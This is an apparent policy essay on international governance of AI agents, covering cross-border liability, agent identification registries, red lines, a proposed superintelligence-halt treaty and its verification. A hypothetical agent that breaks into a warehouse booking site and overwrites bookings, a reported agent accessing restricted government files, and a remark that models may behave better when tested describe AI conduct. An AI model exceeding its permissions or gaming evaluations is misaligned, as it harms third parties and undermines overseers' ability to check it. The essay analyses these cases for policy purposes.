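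General principles can also gain force through the courts. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legal article, argues that the Convention's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. Similarly, a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care in a negligence case could note that dozens of governments have accepted, through the OECD Principles, the need for a way to override a harmful system. A company with no such mechanism would then struggle to defend itself, even though the OECD Principles impose no penalty.

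The best defence of the principles is that shared terms help national rules fit together. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa regard the G7 framework that includes the code as a promising sign of international alignment. For example, if a firm sells an ordering agent in several countries that all use the OECD definition, it can decide once which of its products are AI systems and describe them in one set of documents. With different national definitions, the firm would have to repeat this work for each country, because a forecasting program might be an AI system in one and ordinary software in another.

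That advantage currently extends only to the definition of an AI system. Two countries can agree on what an AI system is and still impose different duties on the company that sells it. Researchers and AI companies do not even share a definition of an agent. The ITU found in 2025 that no formal standard yet specified how agents should communicate with each other or what should restrain an agent that modifies itself. A firm that wanted to prove its agent was under control would have to make the case separately in each country.

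## Are new international rules needed, and could they be enforced?

The lack of shared rules matters most when an agent does damage abroad. Suppose a Brazilian coffee exporter uses an agent to book storage in European ports. The agent runs on a US laboratory's model in a rented data centre in Singapore. When a German warehouse company's booking site rejects its request, the agent finds a flaw in the site, gets past the login and overwrites other customers' bookings with its own, although nobody told it to break in. The warehouse closes for two days while staff rebuild the list, and the warehouse company loses €400,000.

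### Who could act?

The German police could open an investigation, but most of the records are abroad. Germany, Brazil and the United States belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members help each other obtain electronic evidence of crimes. But breaking into a computer is generally a crime only if a person does it deliberately, so there may be no crime to investigate. The warehouse company can still collect evidence for a civil claim. It might get the laboratory's logs through a US court, which can order a company in its district to hand over documents for a foreign lawsuit. It would need a separate procedure in Singapore to get the data centre's records.

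Private companies employ the people best placed to stop the agent. Within minutes, the exporter can revoke the agent's passwords, the laboratory can cut off the agent's access to the model, and the data centre can suspend the account. A German court could order the exporter to stop, but it can't enforce that order in Brazil by itself.

A German court could also award damages, because the harm occurred in Germany. To collect the money in Brazil, the warehouse company would first need Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to recognise the judgment. Suing the laboratory wouldn't be easy either, since the loss is purely financial. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that diverging national regimes leave governments and companies without shared rules on attribution and responsibility when harm crosses borders.

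Similar problems arose in a real case in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent accessed public and restricted files linked to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*). The company described the exposed material as aggregate data and file names, found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said it had notified officials after discovering the activity (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about the delay of nearly three months (Fortune, 2026, *'Expressed my disappointment'*). Even Australia, a wealthy country and a close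 US ally, learned of the breach from the company responsible, and a small warehouse firm could expect less information.

### What a state owes its neighbours

Governments can be responsible to each other for damage done by private companies. In the classic case, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland across the border in Washington state. In 1941, a tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to operate under controls. International courts have since developed this into a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent significant harm to other states, but not to guarantee that none occurs.

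Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* applies this duty to AI agents and would extend it to harm suffered by companies and individuals abroad. It calls the duty only "arguably" binding, which is wise. Governments disagree about whether such a binding duty exists for harm done through computer networks, and the UN's norms for state behaviour online are voluntary. States are also usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

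Brazil would therefore probably owe Germany nothing for the first break-in, because the loss was small by the standards of international law and no official had reason to expect it. That could change if agents from the same service broke into ten more warehouses and Brazil ignored Germany's warnings. The same reasoning applies to the United States, where the laboratory is, and to Singapore, where the agent runs. Each publicly reported incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so a good reporting system would strengthen this existing duty without anyone amending it.

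Even a clear breach might have few consequences. An international court can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. An injured state can respond with sanctions, but Germany would be unlikely to start a trade dispute over one booking list. Just Security points out that there is no central enforcement mechanism and that divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council.

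### Applying the law that exists

Some experts would rely mainly on these existing duties. The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. Existing law has the advantage that it already binds governments that would never sign a new treaty, and it also covers technologies not yet invented. In Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, the case against a single global AI agency is that AI raises different problems in different fields, so the UN would do better to update the bodies it has.

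The main objection is that the warehouse company's problem isn't a lack of principles. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*, which also favours building on existing law, lists weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national rules among the gaps. The scientific panel itself calls agentic AI a "step change" and says institutions designed to oversee static models aren't suited to it.

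Supporters can reply that governments could fix much of this without agreeing on any new principle. They could specify what reasonable care by a state means, for example by requiring data centres to know who their customers are and to act on foreign warnings within a day. They could also widen the agreements under which courts recognise each other's judgments. A Hague convention of 2019 provides for such recognition among its members, but for accidents between strangers it mainly covers injury and damage to physical property, and an overwritten booking list is neither. This is a good answer, although agreeing on all these details would mean negotiating something close to a new set of rules.

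### Duties written for agents

Other proposals would add duties suited to how agents work. Signé and Yee Amezaga (2026), in *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, describe how agents strain existing governance models and outline what practical oversight should involve. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) covers technical measures, including ways to report incidents, undo an agent's actions and separate agents' traffic from people's.

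The central idea is agent identification. Tech Policy Press compares an agent's ID to a serial number, which connects a product to its documentation and history. A system for the warehouse case could work like this:

1. A registry checks which company is responsible for the agent and issues an ID.
2. The agent presents the ID, with a digital signature that is hard to forge, whenever it contacts another company's system.
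3. That system verifies the signature and stores the ID in its log.
4. After an incident, an investigator asks the registry who is behind the ID.

The agent would have been very unlikely to present its ID while breaking in, but it would have presented it earlier that night when it asked for storage space. The warehouse company could then have had the exporter's name by morning, and might also have been able to void the bookings automatically.

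Through incident reporting, others would learn about the danger. A deadline like the 24 hours in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might not have helped Australia much, because the 24 hours start only when the company becomes aware of the problem. If OpenAI didn't notice for weeks what its agent had done, it could have met that deadline and still not told Australia until September. A duty to report therefore has to include looking for incidents, for instance by checking agents' logs every day for access to systems they had no permission to use.

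Shared tests would let one country rely on another's results. *Governing AI Agents*, a policy paper, recommends that AI laboratories and major deployers make voluntary commitments on agents, with independent verification and certification. A shared test might check whether a booking agent stops trying when a site refuses it. Passing wouldn't prove that the agent always stops, since models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it.

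Requiring agents to be registered would work better on careless companies than on determined criminals, who won't register theirs. AI Frontiers notes that investigators eventually traced the agents in the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI, but warns that a malicious user could cover their tracks and that an agent that nobody controls might run on poorly monitored computers. Drivers can evade number plate rules too, but plates are still useful because the police can stop a car without them. Banks, data centres and booking sites could likewise refuse unidentified agents or give them less access.

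Privacy is the more troubling concern. If a registry recorded every check, its operators could work out which clinics, lawyers and political groups a person's agent had contacted. Websites should therefore be able to verify an agent's signature without informing the registry of the visit, and the registry should reveal who is responsible for the agent only after a documented incident. Authoritarian governments may not accept those limits, which is a reason to have several registries instead of one.

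### Banning some kinds of autonomy

A ban would be simpler to explain than a registry. Just Security reports that more than 300 experts and 90 organisations issued a Global Call for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with particular concern about agents that act in the world. The idea builds on earlier proposals such as the Beijing red line on self-copying and self-improvement, and on Mitchell and colleagues' argument against fully autonomous agents. Supporters argue that governments need not wait for a disaster, because some capabilities are too dangerous to manage case by case. A clear line also protects a cautious company from competitors who would otherwise cross it first.

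It is difficult to decide where to draw the line, since scales of autonomy classify even an invoice-paying agent differently. Governments could avoid some of this difficulty by banning actions instead of levels of autonomy. For example, they might forbid anyone to run an agent that copies itself onto computers without the owners' permission. Investigators could establish a violation from the copies, without having to decide how autonomous the agent was. A modest precedent for such a narrow commitment came in November 2024, when the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement, but both governments could make it because it was easy to understand and neither wanted AI to control that decision.

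An action-based ban would have made the warehouse break-in clearly illegal but wouldn't have prevented it, since the exporter didn't intend it. Bans work best against people who would otherwise choose the forbidden option. To prevent this kind of accident, the exporter needed better limits on its agent. Governments are also far from the agreement the Global Call wanted, with less than a month of the year left.

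### Halting the most advanced development

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The halt is meant to begin before AI systems can automate AI research.

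The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in a training run:

| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and the coalition monitors it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

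Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so the exporter's agent could stay in operation.

A limit on computing power isn't enough, because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Supporters of a halt have to accept these restrictions on what scientists may study, which are much more intrusive than counting chips.

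The argument for accepting this burden starts with the size of the possible loss. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that nuclear regulators require precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. They also argue that nobody can solve the problem alone. A US pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a US-Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. The limits that AI companies have proposed for themselves apply only as long as each company agrees to them.

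Politics is the biggest obstacle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that an agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the US lead, imposing costs on industry and creating some risk of authoritarian control. They reply that attitudes can change suddenly, and that leaders who want a treaty in an emergency will need a draft and a working way to track chips. They suggest introducing the agreement in stages. Preparing a treaty and a way to track chips makes sense even for people unsure about the danger, because an option to stop is worth having if the preparation isn't too burdensome. The full halt is harder to justify to anyone who puts the risk far below 10%, and there is no agreed way to estimate that risk.

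### What outsiders can verify

An agreement between rivals needs some way to detect cheating. AI chips are the best place to start checking because so few companies can make them. The scientific panel reports that at several steps in the supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. These companies include ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC for leading-edge production and Nvidia for chip design. About 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China.

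Even so, a forbidden training run needn't be conspicuous. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, the time needed to reach the treaty's upper limit is:

10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 29,000 days for one chip

A thousand chips could complete such a training run in 29 days, using somewhat more than a megawatt of electricity, no more than many ordinary factories use. Satellites can find the huge sites where companies train leading models, but they probably wouldn't find a site this small. Inspectors would need to know where the chips went after they were made, so Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and mandatory reporting with surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

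Much of what matters about a business agent is even harder to observe:

| What an inspector wants to know | What can be checked from outside | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Production and sales records | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began |
| What a data centre is doing | Its size and power use | Whether it is training a new model or running an old one |
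| What a published model can do | Anyone can download and test it | Private copies that someone has modified |
| What an agent may do inside a company | The effects on banks, customers and suppliers | Its permissions, instructions and internal actions |
| Whether researchers are working on a forbidden method | Publications and changes in staff | Unpublished ideas and small experiments |

A company could show an inspector an agent with a €5,000 payment limit and remove the limit later the same day. Governments have trouble checking even the AI laboratories. The panel says that although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

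Other companies' records could partly solve this. If the exporter's agent paid €50,000 without approval, the exporter's bank would have a record that the exporter couldn't alter. An investigator could compare the bank's payments with the limits the exporter had declared, and the bank could enforce those limits itself. These checks work only when an agent's actions involve someone outside the company. When an agent trains its successor inside a laboratory, no bank has a record of it, so verification is weakest for automated AI research, the activity that the treaty's supporters most need to verify.

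### Why other technical rules are binding

National governments, rather than a world police force, enforce most international technical rules. In aviation, countries must recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet minimum international standards. A government can declare that it will depart from a standard, but this may be expensive. For example, the United States assesses foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to US airports. At sea, port inspectors can detain foreign ships that violate safety conventions, whatever flag they fly. A carmaker that doesn't comply with UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software can't get the approval it needs to sell its cars in many countries.

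A private rule can work the same way. Shops agree in their contracts with banks to follow the security standard for payment cards because they want to accept cards.

In each case, someone controls access to something valuable and can check compliance at that point. Agents have similar checkpoints, since the exporter's agent needs a data centre, a model, a bank account and permission to use booking sites. If the main banks and cloud companies required an ID and a working stop procedure, most business agents would soon have both, including in countries that had signed no agreement. Companies that sell AI-maintained software also need access to markets, so the EU can enforce its security rules on foreign sellers. An AI-designed algorithm is harder to control because a company can use it privately, and customers may never know it exists.

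Relying on these companies would let a few American firms decide which agents could operate, and they might favour their own agents. Governments would have to require equal treatment and give rejected companies a way to appeal. Even then, a country without large banks, cloud companies or markets would have little influence over the rules.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

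The United States opposes binding global rules. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told a summit in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council, he warned against letting international dialogue move toward global governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the US alternative as setting standards in practice by exporting American technology.

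China took the opposite position at the Council and supports a larger role for international institutions. In 2025, it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, while President Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. China might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, even though it supports international institutions.

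The two governments did agree during that visit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But as of 17 November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two powers, but countries such as Australia, Germany and Brazil would benefit only if one of the two passed the warning on.

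The EU relies mainly on its own law, though it has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. The AI Act also applies to foreign providers that put systems on the EU market, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can therefore influence foreign companies without American or Chinese consent, although it has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

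The UN's process is slower but includes everyone. The scientific panel presented its July report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, also have to hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

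The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two obstacles to the UN's ambitions: the United States and China are rivals, and private companies hold most of the capabilities. The New York meeting is therefore very unlikely to produce a treaty to halt AI development. A common definition of a reportable incident, with a contact point in each country, is more realistic. The United States and China will need such a definition for their own channel anyway, and other governments could use it without accepting any limit on the AI they build.
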